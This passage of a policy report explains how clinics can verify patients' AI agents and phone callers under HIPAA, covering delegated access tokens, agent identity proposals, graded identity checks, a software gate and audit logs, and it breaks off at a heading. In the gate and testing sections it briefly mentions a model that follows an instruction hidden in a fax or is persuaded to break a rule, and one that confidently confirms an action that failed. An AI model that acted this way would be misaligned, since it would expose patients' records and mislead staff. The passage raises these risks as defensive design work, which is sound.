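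ChatGPT's Health feature can read a provider's records but cannot change them, and OpenAI describes no way for it to book a visit or phone a clinic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which announced an earlier version, said the links to providers ran through a company called b.well. A clinic's system may therefore receive the request for records from b.well rather than from ChatGPT. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Claude in January 2026, through a company called HealthEx.

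Other agents operate a web browser the way a person would. One example is OpenAI's Operator, cited in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Such an agent can use a patient portal without any record connection if the patient signs in for it or gives it the password. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes giving passwords to agents as a common pattern and singles out health information as an area where the resulting loss of accountability matters.

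An agent that phones needs neither a connection nor a password. The three routes leave the clinic with very different evidence:

| How the agent gets in | What the clinic can see | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Record connection | Which app is asking, for which chart, and what it may read | Cancel the connection |
| Patient's password | That someone has the password | Change the password |
| Phone call | A voice and whatever it claims | Nothing to cancel |

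### What the agent is in law

A patient's AI agent cannot be her personal representative, because HIPAA doesn't count software as a person. Ruth Adler couldn't change this by naming ChatGPT in a power of attorney. The agent's role under HIPAA depends on what it requests.

If Ruth's agent calls to ask when her appointment is, the simplest reading is that Ruth is asking, using the software as a tool. HHS has similarly treated telephone relay services, in which an operator passes messages between a deaf patient and a clinic. The clinic needs no HIPAA contract with the operator because the patient has a chance to object. The comparison is limited because federal rules generally stop relay operators from keeping a record of the conversation, while an AI agent's maker may store all of it. The clinic must still verify that the agent is calling at Ruth's request.

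If Ruth wants her scan report delivered to an app, the agent probably counts as a personal health app under the new privacy rule, which clinics must follow from July 2027. Health Data Management reports that the rule distinguishes apps used primarily by or for the individual from products that act for a health care organization. One company can sell both, so the clinic has to ask which product is involved. OpenAI, for example, offers no business associate agreement for Health in ChatGPT and refers hospitals to a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Valdes calls delivery to the patient's own app a "first party request", meaning the patient is exercising her own right and isn't sending records to somebody else.

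If the agent asks the clinic to send Ruth's notes to her lawyer, the clinic can require the written instruction that the rule allows, because the lawyer is a third party. If a company wants her records for its own purposes, such as recruiting for a drug trial, Ruth has to sign an authorization, even if software delivers the request.

The rule's category for apps fits software that receives files, but it fits poorly when an agent phones to ask a question. The rule does not appear to cover whether a clinic must accept a spoken request from software. It is also unclear whether a clinic's request form counts as a written request from Ruth if an agent fills it in. A cautious clinic can avoid both questions by confirming the request with her.

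The company behind a personal health app generally falls outside HIPAA. However, the Federal Trade Commission has made clear that its own breach rule applies to developers of health apps, according to *Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

### How a patient grants limited access

OAuth is the standard behind many screens that ask a user to sign in and allow access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. SMART on FHIR applies OAuth to medical records. FHIR is a common format for exchanging health data, and SMART is a set of rules for connecting apps to it. If a patient named Ruth wants her AI assistant to keep track of her appointments, she could use SMART on FHIR to let it read them from the clinic's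 records.

1. The assistant sends Ruth to the clinic's own sign-in page, with a list of what it wants to read.
2. Ruth signs in there, so the assistant never receives her password. This step establishes her identity, and it is only as strong as the portal's login.
3. The clinic's page shows her the list and she agrees. Each item is called a scope. The scope "patient/Appointment.read", for example, covers reading one patient's appointments.
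4. The clinic's server issues a token, a string of characters that stands for this permission. It works only for Ruth's chart and the scopes she approved, and it expires, often within an hour or so. A second token may let the assistant renew its access without another sign-in.
5. The assistant presents the token each time it requests something.
6. The clinic's server checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired, that nobody has canceled it, and that its scopes cover the request.
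7. Ruth can cancel the permission without changing her password. A certification rule that HHS published in January 2024 gave record systems one hour to act on such a cancellation.

This arrangement matches patients to their records better than any telephone check, because the server selected the chart when Ruth signed in. The twins who share a landline couldn't open each other's records this way. The software also limits what the agent can do, whereas an agent with Ruth's password can do anything she can.

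A token still can't make up for a weak login. If Daniel knows Ruth's portal password, he can connect his own assistant, which may keep reading her appointments even after she changes the password. To stop it, she would have to remove it from her list of connected apps. Tokens can also be stolen, and NIST points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. A newer method requires the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key.

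The token also shows only that Ruth once allowed this kind of lookup, not that she asked for this one. OpenAI says ChatGPT may offer updates on its own when new records arrive, so a request can reach the clinic while Ruth is asleep. Her earlier approval is enough for reading her appointments, but it would be a poor basis for sending her chart to somebody new.

### When the agent works for a caregiver

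Suppose Edith Dunn has given her daughter Carol a proxy account that covers appointments and bills until the end of December, and Carol asks her own AI assistant to help. The clinic has to check both that Edith authorized Carol and that Carol authorized the assistant.

Carol may see a patient's appointments and bills until December. She allows an AI assistant to read the appointments and test results until the end of January. The assistant should get only the appointments, and only until Carol's own access ends in December. She can't pass on access to the test results because she doesn't have it herself, and she chose not to share the bills. In general, the agent may see only what both people allowed, for as long as both permissions last. South calls this narrowing at each step "scope attenuation".

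The clinic's log should then identify three parties: Edith as the patient, Carol as the user and the assistant as the software acting for her. South recommends tokens that identify the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out, but Carol's case also requires identifying the patient separately. SMART already has separate fields for the patient whose chart is open and the user who signed in, but a clinic would have to make sure its record system combines these with the agent's identity.

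The clinic often won't be able to see the first link, between Edith and Carol. If Carol connects the assistant with Edith's password, the token identifies Edith as the user, and the clinic sees only a patient using an app. Many caregivers borrow the patient's login, so this could easily be the usual case.

OpenAI's product doesn't solve this. The company intends the records connected to Health to be the user's own, and it tells people handling someone else's information to open a separate account or upload files to a separate project. If Carol opens a separate account, she still has to sign in to the clinic's portal, and using Edith's password may be the easiest way. If she downloads Edith's records and uploads them, the clinic has no sign that an AI product is involved.

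Cancelling one permission also has to cancel any that depend on it. If Edith removes Carol in November, the assistant's token should stop working that day. South describes revocation as largely unsolved when agents pass narrower tokens to other agents without contacting the original issuer. The clinic's problem is easier because its own system holds both permissions, so it can check Carol's current status whenever the assistant makes a request. This check doesn't work if the assistant hands the job to another company's agent, or if Carol's authority exists only as a scanned power of attorney that no software reads.

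### Proposals for agent identity

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens to let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the necessary permissions. The first token identifies the user and the second the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out the task, its limits and its expiry. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim. Unless each can authenticate the other, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

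In the same paper, South and colleagues warn against relying on instructions in ordinary language, such as "don't share anything sensitive", to set an agent's limits. They propose that software translate the instruction into exact rules, which the user then approves and ordinary code enforces. They leave testing the reliability of that translation to later work.

Tobin South was also lead editor of the OpenID Foundation paper, so the two aren't independent endorsements of the same idea. That paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one organization controls both the agent and the data, but may fall short when an agent crosses from one organization to another. A patient's agent always crosses between organizations. South also notes that when an agent acts through a browser, its actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

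The federal work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked the public how agents should prove authority they hold "on behalf of" someone. The first effort would cover agents inside businesses but not external agents from untrusted sources. A clinic would have to treat an unfamiliar assistant calling about Ruth as one of these external agents.

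The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). The project is still at the comment stage, and its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" is the current administration's term for AI.) The OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a separate NIST request for information about AI agent security, wrote that the underlying identity systems were still maturing. NIST also reports that FIDO, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early phases of looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user. Clinics probably shouldn't wait for a federal standard for patients' agents.

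### What the proposals would prove on a phone call

Suppose Ruth's assistant phones the clinic's agent to ask when she is due on Thursday. These proposals depend mainly on signed data, but an ordinary phone line carries sound, so the assistant would have to read a signed token aloud. These tokens often run to several hundred characters. If the clinic's agent misheard one character in a thousand (an invented and generous rate), an 800-character token would arrive intact 45% of the time (0.999⁸⁰⁰). Reading it aloud would also leave a working credential in both companies' recordings. The two agents therefore need a data connection alongside the call, perhaps linked to it by a short spoken number.

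For phone calls, the most useful proposal may be to ask Ruth directly. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which a service sends an approval request to the user's own device while the agent waits. The request can describe the exact action, such as "An assistant on the phone is asking for the time of your Thursday appointment. Allow?" This is safer than texting a code for the assistant to read back, because an assistant or impostor with access to Ruth's messages could read the code without her knowing.

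South also covers Web Bot Auth, a draft method that lets the company running an agent sign the agent's web traffic. The table applies to calls that have a data connection alongside them.

| Proposal | What the clinic could confirm | What it still couldn't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' three tokens | Ruth's account authorized this agent for this task until a set date | That Ruth controls the account |
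| South's two-identity token | Which user and which agent are involved | A caregiver's right to act for the patient |
| Approval request to Ruth's device | Someone with her device allowed this disclosure | That Ruth was the one who tapped |
| Web Bot Auth | Which company runs the agent | Which patient sent it, if any |
| NIST's project | Nothing yet | Everything above |

None of these measures would stop a legitimate agent from mishandling the information it receives. For example, it could put the appointment in a calendar that Ruth still shares with Daniel. South and NIST also both warn that users who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading, so a clinic should request approval only for actual disclosures.

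### Should clinics block patients' agents?

Blocking patients' AI agents could obstruct the right of access. Some patients find phoning hard because they have trouble speaking, know little English or work during office hours, and an AI agent may be the first thing that lets them handle calls without another person's help. A clinic that hangs up on AI callers but answers requests made in other ways has probably not denied anyone access. A patient with no other workable way to ask would have a much stronger complaint. The right covers records, so a clinic doesn't violate it by refusing to let AI agents book appointments.

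Clinics have less freedom to refuse record connections. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, a commercial compliance guide, says OCR will treat denying a patient access through an app as a violation unless the connection would endanger the provider's systems. A separate federal law penalizes unjustified interference with access to electronic health information ("information blocking"). HHS planned a further rule on information blocking and app interfaces, expected in November 2026, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*.

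The case for blocking AI assistants is that software makes false requests easy to make. If a clinic relaxed its checks for them, an impostor with a stolen list of patients could have a program claim to be each patient's assistant. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH) also objected to parts of the original HIPAA proposal because they would give apps outside HIPAA more patient information, possibly without the patient's knowledge. Hospitals would rather not be blamed for such transfers, but the worry is reasonable. If Daniel connected an assistant with Ruth's password, it would be an app outside HIPAA receiving her information, possibly without her knowledge.

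A ban on AI callers would do little about this, because an impostor can program software to identify itself as Ruth. The ban would mostly block assistants that are openly identified as AI. It would also push patients toward sharing their passwords, which leaves the clinic with less evidence than before. NIST makes a similar point about consumer agents in general, saying that people will go on sharing their passwords unless the secure way is also the easy way.

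It makes more sense to treat an assistant without proof of authorization like any other unverified caller. If it asks for Ruth's records, the clinic's agent should log the request and have someone call her at the number on her chart. If the assistant isn't hers, the call will alert her that somebody is using one in her name.

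## Which checks should an agent apply to which requests?

An agent should ask for more proof when a mistake would do more harm. It can give office hours to anyone, but it shouldn't add a proxy to a chart until the patient has confirmed the request in private. No federal agency or professional body appears to have published a schedule that matches requests to checks, so the grades in the table are inferred from the law and the harm a mistake could do. HIPAA allows for such grades, since HHS lets clinics rely on professional judgment and industry standards when they design their checks.

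In the table, a "code" is sent to a phone number that was in the chart before the call, and a "portal login" uses two factors.

| Request | Check | What the agent may say before the check | If the caller can't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours, directions, standard instructions | None | Anything public | Not needed |
| Book a new visit | None against the chart; take a name, birth date and callback number | Open slots | Staff take the booking |
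| Confirm a visit | Record match, plus a code or portal login | How the check works | Send the details to the patient's existing contact, or call that number |
| Move or cancel a visit | Same as confirming, plus a notice to the patient | How the check works; it may also take a message | Staff keep the slot until they reach the patient |
| Read out one result | Portal login | How to get results | Staff call the number on file |
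| Release a full record | Portal login on an account opened with an identity document, or a request form plus a callback | How to make a request, and that the clinic has logged this one | Staff arrange another proof before the legal deadline |
| Change a phone number or email address | Portal login plus a code to the old number | Nothing about the details on file | Staff check identity by another route before the new number can receive codes |
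| Add a proxy | Patient's portal login and private confirmation; the proxy proves their own identity | How to apply | Staff speak to the patient alone, or read the legal papers |

The same grades apply to a caregiver the patient named. The agent sends the code to the caregiver's own number on file and then discusses only the subjects the patient chose.

### Office hours and new visits

An agent doesn't need to verify identity before sharing public facts, such as directions to a clinic, because an impostor gains nothing from them. Asking for a birth date first would only put more PHI into the transcript.

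A new patient has no chart to disclose. Open.cx's *Implementation Guide*, a vendor's advice on automated scheduling, calls for basic intake when booking a new patient but requires verification before moving, canceling or discussing an existing visit.

Requests from existing patients for another visit are harder to handle. If the agent says "I see you were here in May," it has already disclosed a past visit. It can instead book the visit as if for a new patient and leave staff to attach the booking to the chart.

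The phone number the agent collects has to stay with that booking. If the software copies it into the chart, an impostor can replace Ruth Adler's number by booking a visit in her name, without going through the check for changing contact details.

### Confirming, moving and canceling

Many clinics confirm appointments for anyone who knows a few facts about the patient. UNC Adams School of Dentistry's *Patient Identity Verification Policy* tells staff to ask for a name, a birth date and at least one more identifier, such as a phone number. Callier Center's *Verification of Patient Identification*, from a university clinic in Texas, accepts three or more non-public items from the patient's record. Daniel Adler would pass under either policy. Kelly Pickens, a health care attorney quoted by the trade publisher AAPC, warns that a caller could be an ex-spouse who knows the patient's Social Security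 number.

A dental practice might still reasonably accept such facts before confirming a cleaning, as long as the chart contains no objection from the patient. Revealing a cleaning to the wrong person does little harm, and requiring a code would turn away more honest callers. At a cancer clinic, the appointment itself suggests the illness, so a code is worth requiring even though more honest callers will fail the check.

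When a caller can't receive a code, the agent can say, "If we have a visit under those details, we'll send the time to the contact we already hold," instead of answering on the call. This gets Ruth her answer without telling an impostor anything. It only works if the contact is private, which staff should ask about at check-in.

Canceling an appointment can harm the patient even if the agent reveals nothing. Suppose Daniel's friend asks the agent to cancel Ruth's Thursday visit, and the agent says only that it will pass on the request. If the software then frees the slot, Ruth will arrive to find no appointment and may wait weeks for another. HIPAA's Security Rule requires clinics to protect electronic PHI from improper alteration as well as disclosure.

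A clinic shouldn't ignore an unverified caller who asks to cancel a patient's visit, because a son may truthfully report that his mother is in the hospital and can't come. The agent can take his message without confirming that she has a visit. Staff then hold the slot until they reach the patient or are satisfied with the explanation. Some slots will go unused, but that does less harm than canceling a patient's scan because a stranger asked.

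### Results and full records

An impostor usually learns more from a test result than from an appointment time, and the clinic can't take the result back. Results get the higher grade because of that harm, since HIPAA doesn't rank the two. Patients without a portal account need an equally good way to get their results, such as a call from a staff member to the number on file. Pickens considers it acceptable to give out PHI by phone when the clinic initiates contact and obtains the patient's permission. Staff should also handle results that a clinician wants to explain in person, however well the caller has proved her identity.

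Releasing a full record exposes all of a patient's information at once, but few people need the full record during the call. The clinic can use the response time HIPAA allows to call the patient back, compare the request form with the chart and ask about an unfamiliar delivery address. These steps take a few minutes of the patient's time. Requiring everyone to submit a notarized form or visit the office could create an unreasonable barrier, which the privacy rule forbids.

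If a patient asks for her scan report and fails the identity check, the agent should log the request before transferring her, because the legal deadline for responding still applies.

### Changing contact details and adding proxies

An agent should apply a stronger check before changing a phone number than before reading out one result, even though the change discloses nothing at the time. Someone who hears Ruth's scan result learns only that result, but someone who replaces her phone number receives her later codes, callbacks and appointment notices, and can use them to ask for every other result. Ruth also stops receiving the codes she needs to get in, and she may not find out why until she misses a visit.

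When a patient asks to change her phone number, the best check combines her portal login with a code sent to the old number. People often change numbers because they have lost the old phone, so the clinic also needs another way to verify them. Staff can look at an identity document at the next visit, arrange a remote document check, or accept the word of someone whose identity they have verified. Until one of these checks is complete, the clinic can use the new number to arrange it, but shouldn't send codes or medical details there.

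A notice to the old number normally helps, because the real patient can object. For Ruth it could be dangerous, since the old number may be the landline she shared with Daniel. The agent can ask the caller whether a notice is safe, but an impostor would say no, so a caller who says no should go to a trained employee, who can verify her another way and skip the notice. The notice should never include the new number.

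Adding a proxy gives another person lasting access, so Ruth should make the request herself, and staff should confirm it with her when she is alone. If Naomi relies on a power of attorney instead, the agent can tell her how to apply and can accept the document, but staff must read it.

### The software gate

A language model may fail to follow a rule, or a persuasive caller may get it to break one. The clinic can avoid relying on the model's judgment by placing ordinary software between the model and the record system. This software records whether the caller passed a check and controls what the model receives.

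In *Designing Secure Caller Identity Authentication Flows for Voice Agents*, Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski, engineers at ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, describe a version of this design. The agent that greets callers can't access account data. A checking tool returns success or failure, and only callers who pass can reach a separate agent that can use the data.

For a clinic, the gate could work as follows:

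1. The call starts as unverified. The model can use functions that give public information, show open slots and take messages.
2. The caller asks for something, and the model calls the matching function. The gate looks up the grade for that function. The model can't lower the grade by describing a test result as an appointment.
3. The model passes the caller's answers to the checking tool, which compares them with the chart and returns only "pass", "fail" or "locked".
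4. If the caller passes, the gate stores the patient's record number, the caller's role, the check used and an expiry time. The model can't edit this entry.
5. The gate fetches the permitted fields for that patient. For a confirmed visit, these might be the date, time and place, without the diagnosis or the notes.
6. The pass ends with the call. If the caller asks about another patient or hands the phone to somebody else, the gate starts again at step 1.

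In step 5, the gate takes the record number from its own entry, so the model can't use Ruth's pass to open her neighbor's chart, even if it misreads a number or follows an instruction hidden in a fax.

The gate also needs narrow credentials. Ideally the record system issues a credential that covers one patient and a few fields and expires within minutes. If the clinic's system offers only a broad background account, the gate should hold that login and give the model a short list of functions, because a model that has the login can bypass the gate.

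Hamming's *Voice Agent Caller Identity Testing Checklist*, from a company that sells testing for voice agents, separates fields that the model may see from fields that only trusted tools hold. In its example, the model sees the caller's first name but not the account number or the confidence of the match. A cancer clinic should withhold the first name too. If Daniel phones from the old landline listed in Ruth's record and the agent answers "Hello, Ruth," he learns that she is a patient there.

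Small design choices can undo the gate's protection. Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski also describe a counter that rises with each correct answer and opens access at three. Suppose the agent has ten questions and an impostor knows the answers to four. If only correct answers count, the agent can keep asking until the impostor reaches three. The gate also has to count wrong answers and end the check when they reach a limit. In another of their examples, the tool returns descriptive text along with the result. That text must not reveal which answer was wrong, because the model may read it out.

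The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and AI developers, gives some general support for this approach. It cautions that many workflows don't need an agent and would be better served by fixed, validated "skills" (CHAI, 2026). Checking a code against a stored value is an obvious candidate for such a skill.

### What the gate can't fix

The gate checks identity against whatever details the clinic enrolled. If a clerk entered Daniel's cell phone as Ruth's, the software will send him every code and record every check as passed. Staff should therefore confirm phone numbers when the patient is present with an identity document. That is also a good time to ask who else uses the phone and who may hear about appointments.

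Identity checks can't rule out coercion, because a coerced patient is who she says she is. She could sign in and read out the right number while someone stands beside her and listens. The agent might notice another voice, but it can't reliably tell a helpful sister from a threatening partner. A clinic can let patients arrange in advance that nobody will discuss certain visits by phone. Staff would have to set and remove this restriction in person, because otherwise someone could force the patient to lift it during a call.

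When people borrow phones, a code check can reject the patient or accept someone else. A patient who calls from a neighbor's phone may be unable to receive a code, while a relative who picks up the patient's unlocked phone can easily receive one. Caller ID doesn't solve this problem, and Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski advise using it only when the customer has opted in or when it is combined with another check.

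The gate also can't stop the model from inventing an appointment or repeating something the caller said earlier. If someone gives a function the wrong grade, the software will apply that mistake to every call.

### Retries and refusals

The gate should count wrong answers for each patient across all calls, and watch for failures spread over many patients. Three wrong answers in a day is a reasonable starting limit for personal facts, although no study establishes that number. For codes, Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski recommend an expiry of three to five minutes, while NIST allows ten. They also suggest that the agent confirm what it heard. Otherwise, a patient with a strong accent could use up her attempts without making a mistake. Most callers can avoid this problem by typing the code on the keypad.

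A refusal should sound the same whether the clinic has no such patient, the answer was wrong or the patient has asked the clinic not to speak to the caller. If the agent says "I've sent a code" only when it finds a chart, anyone can use it to learn who is a patient. It should instead say "If those details match our records, a code is on its way," whether or not it finds a chart. The agent also shouldn't mention the last digits of the phone number, because they can help an impostor work out which phone to get hold of.

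If the agent mishears an honest caller's name, neutral wording will leave the caller waiting for a code that never comes. After about a minute, the agent should therefore offer every caller a transfer, in the same words.

### Handover to trained staff

A medical emergency comes before any identity check. CHAI recommends that voice agents escalate clinical red flags unconditionally. A caller with chest pain shouldn't have to find a verification code first, and the agent can escalate the call without opening his chart.

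For other calls, staff should see which check the caller passed and for which request. If they see only "verified", a clerk might read a biopsy result to someone who passed only the check for moving an appointment. Staff also need the authority to solve the problem, and should be able to call the patient, weigh a relative's explanation and recognize possible abuse. They also need permission to refuse a caller who is in a hurry, since impostors have repeatedly persuaded help desk staff to bypass their own procedures.

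When the office is closed, the agent can record the request and tell the caller when to expect a callback. Sending the caller to a voicemail box that no one checks is, in practice, the same as refusing the request.

### Testing before launch

The scripts for a test should cover both impostors and people entitled to help.

| Scripted caller | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Daniel's friend, who knows every fact in Ruth's chart | Learns nothing about Ruth |
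| A caller who asks which answer was wrong | Hears the standard refusal |
| A caller who books a visit with a new phone number, then calls back and asks for a code | The code goes to the old number |
| A caller who claims to work for Ruth's cardiologist | Goes to staff |
| Ruth, with a new ZIP code | Passes another way or reaches staff |
| Ana Reyes, whose husband has named her in his chart | Hears the arrival time but no earlier findings |
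| Carol Dunn, who has no recorded permission | Leaves a message, and staff reply |
| A patient who speaks through a device with a synthetic voice | Gets the same treatment as any other patient |
| A patient using a borrowed phone | Reaches a workable alternative |

Testers need to run each script with several accents, noise levels and phone connections. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* suggests three stages of testing: single synthetic requests, replayed recordings, then full conversations with a simulated caller. An agent can confidently confirm an action that failed, so testers have to check the record system as well as the transcript. Hamming's *Healthcare Appointment Scheduling Voice Agent Testing* lists paths to test, including cancellations, duplicate bookings and waitlists. The company's identity checklist adds lookups that return no match, two matches or an outdated match, which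 would cover the case of the twins who share a landline.

A small test can make a check look safer than it is. If none of *n* independent scripted impostors gets through, the 95% upper confidence bound on their true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 9.5% after 30 calls and 1% after 300. These figures apply only to impostors who behave like the scripted ones, so a clinic should also pay someone to try methods the scripts left out.

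Tests have to cover the fallback too. They should measure how many legitimate callers reach a person, how long they wait and whether the promised callback happens. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* separates three kinds of transfer: those that policy requires, those that the agent rightly makes out of caution and those that happen after it fails at a task it should have completed. Only the last kind counts as failure. Without that distinction, a manager might try to reduce all transfers, including the ones that protect patients.

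The same framework recommends planting wrong outputs to test whether people accept them. A clinic could transfer a few scripted impostors to staff, marked as "verified", and see whether staff ask any further questions.

### What published guidance supports

The best-supported rule is that an agent must verify a caller before it discusses or changes anything in a chart. The UNC policy and Hamming's scheduling checklist both cover changes as well as disclosures. The policy comes from a single dental school and the checklist from a company that sells tests, so they show that the rule is workable but not how well it protects patients. CHAI's *Agentic AI* lists reliable caller identity verification as one focus for voice scheduling, but it doesn't assign a check to each kind of request.

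Expert groups also agree that agents need a human fallback. In *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for secure identity verification, clear escalation paths and adversarial testing of the escalation triggers. Their recommendations come from expert consensus rather than a trial, and they overlap with CHAI's because Michael Choma contributed to both.

The hospital identification rules, now part of the Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care*, support only the record match.

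Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is broader and covers scheduling and patient communication. It recommends strict access controls, limiting data to the minimum necessary, and asking vendors how they tested their tools. These recommendations support narrow credentials and local testing. But the guidance suggests that hospitals check administrative tools less often than tools that inform clinical decisions. A scheduling agent is administrative, yet it can reveal a cancer visit to an estranged husband, so a clinic should decide how often to check an agent based on what it can disclose or change. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the commission has since released a voluntary certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* describes further playbooks with baseline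 controls in eight areas.

Other bodies offer less guidance. AHIMA, the professional association for health information managers, published an article on HIPAA security and AI in June 2026, according to its *Journal of AHIMA*, but it appears to have no standard for how an AI agent should check callers. In CMS's *Patient Facing Apps*, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pledge that their assistants will access health information securely and with the patient's consent, but the pledge covers tools that patients use, not agents that answer a clinic's phone.

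The placement of each request in the table is therefore still an inference, as are the neutral wording about codes and the ranking of a phone number change above a single result. CHAI's testing framework can't yet confirm these choices because it doesn't measure how often an agent admits impostors or rejects genuine callers. A clinic that adopts the table should measure both rates and move a request up or down if the results justify it.

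Approval procedures can also lag behind, and a grading scheme can't protect patients from agents that haven't been graded. CHAI describes one health system with roughly three times as many agents built in approved low-code tools as uses that had cleared formal review.

### One reusable check or room to ask for more

Some patient-access advocates, such as Kristen Valdes, want patients to prove their identity once and reuse that proof everywhere, but hospital technology chiefs and health organizations want discretion to ask for more proof.

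The market is moving toward reusable checks. Datavant's *Patient Access in the Age of Interoperability* announces that the company, which handles records requests, is adding the identity service ID.me to its process for patients. Biometric Update's *Healthcare builds new identity infrastructure as fraud and interoperability pressures grow* reports a wider shift toward stronger verification, driven partly by portal fraud and AI impersonation. Both companies have an interest in that shift, Datavant as a seller and Biometric Update as the industry's trade press.

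A clinic can meet much of both demands by accepting a reusable login as proof of identity at every grade in the table, while separately checking that the requester has authority to make the request and that the record belongs to the right patient.

The two sides would still disagree about a clinic that accepts the login as genuine but wants another identity check because its staff feel uneasy. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as a phone number that changed yesterday or a request to send the whole chart to a new address. Unease alone is a poor reason, because the extra checks are likely to burden callers with unfamiliar accents or complicated families the most. The clinic should write down in advance which warning signs justify a second check, apply them to everyone and offer at least two ways to pass.

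## What should the audit trail record, and what follows a wrong disclosure?

An audit trail should let a clinic reconstruct a request months later, including any mistake in identifying the caller. HIPAA requires clinics to log activity but lets them decide most of what the log contains. A clinic's log can therefore be lawful even if it lists Ruth Adler as the caller when the caller was a friend of her estranged husband.

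### What the Security Rule requires now

The Security Rule is the part of HIPAA that protects electronic PHI, which includes an agent's transcripts and whatever it fetches from a chart. It binds both the clinic and its vendors. Under section 164.312, which appears in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, they must:

- give each user a unique name or number for tracking that user
- record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic PHI
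- verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed

Section 164.308 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires regular review of audit logs, access reports and incident reports. Neither section specifies what a log entry must contain. HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) confirms that the rule doesn't specify what to collect or how often to review it. A clinic has to decide both from its own risk analysis. HHS also tells clinics to restrict access to the logs, since an intruder who can edit them can hide what happened.

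The rule lets a clinic grant access to "software programs" as well as people, but it requires unique identification only for users, which it defines as persons or entities. If a phone agent, a reminder service and a billing tool share one background account, no one can tell from the record system's log which of them acted, and it isn't clear that this arrangement breaks the rule.

### How long a clinic must keep its logs

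Section 164.316 requires organizations to keep security policies for six years, along with a written record of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires them to document. eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* doesn't mention logs. Schellman, a firm that assesses security compliance, presents the argument that logs are included because HHS describes audit trails as records of "activity", the same word the retention rule uses. The University of Oregon lists audit logs among the HIPAA records it keeps for six years.

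The narrower reading fits the text better. The six years apply to activity that the rule requires a clinic to document, and section 164.312 requires clinics to "record and examine" activity but does not classify the resulting records as documentation. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposed revision, keeps the six years for documentation but would let clinics keep logs for as long as is "reasonable and appropriate". That choice would make little sense if HHS believed that clinics already had to keep every log for six years.

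HIPAA probably doesn't require clinics to keep raw logs, such as a list of every database query, for six years. But other provisions apply to much of what an agent's log contains. Patients can ask about certain disclosures from the past six years. The privacy rule, as Bricker Graydon reprints it, also requires clinics to keep for six years whatever they need to prove that they handled a wrong disclosure properly. HHS has six years to start a penalty case. A clinic could reasonably keep one complete entry per request for six years and delete the raw logs sooner.

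### The proposed revision and its delay

The 2025 proposal would close the gap for software. It would require a unique identifier for every "technology asset" as well as every user, so each agent would need its own. Systems would have to record all activity in real time, including each time electronic PHI is viewed, copied or changed, and alert staff to signs of unauthorized activity. HHS suggests that a large organization might use software to find suspicious patterns, while employees at a small practice might read the logs several times a week.

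The proposal would also require clinics to obtain written verification every 12 months that their vendors had put the required technical safeguards in place, based on an analysis by someone with security expertise. A clinic that delegated a security task to a vendor would remain liable for compliance.

HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine reported that HHS had moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The firm suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Alston & Bird also considers a final rule in some form likely (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026). HHS says the current rule stays in effect until then. A clinic can give its phone agent a separate account now, which costs little and makes every later investigation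 easier.

### Why the accounting of disclosures misses impostors

HIPAA gives patients a right to an accounting, which is a list of certain disclosures. Under section 164.528, the list covers up to six years and gives the date, recipient, content and purpose of each disclosure. The clinic has 60 days to supply it, with one possible extension of 30 days, and the first list in any 12 months is free.

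Almost nothing that a phone agent releases has to be included in an accounting of disclosures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, as well as those made to the patient, to relatives involved in the patient's care, or under a signed authorization.

The exemption for patients applies only if the recipient was the patient, so a release to an impostor belongs on the list. But the clinic compiles the list from its log, so if Daniel's friend passes the check as Ruth, the log shows a release to the patient and the clinic leaves it out. The release stays off the list until somebody doubts the entry. Similarly, if a company falsely claims to be treating a patient and the clinic accepts the claim, the clinic leaves that release out under the exemption for treatment.

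Congress asked for a fuller list of disclosures in 2009. Bricker Graydon's *Proposed Rule Modifies HIPAA's Accounting of Disclosures Requirements* describes the HHS proposal that followed in 2011, which would also have given patients the right to see who had opened their electronic records. The 2020 edition of the regulation does not include that right.

Even that report would have listed the agent's account, or Ruth herself, instead of the friend. It could still have helped by showing a call at a time when Ruth hadn't called. A clinic can voluntarily offer something similar by showing patients in the portal when somebody called in their name and what kind of request the caller made. The list should leave out names and reasons for refusals, in case Daniel has Ruth's portal password.

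### What an adequate record contains

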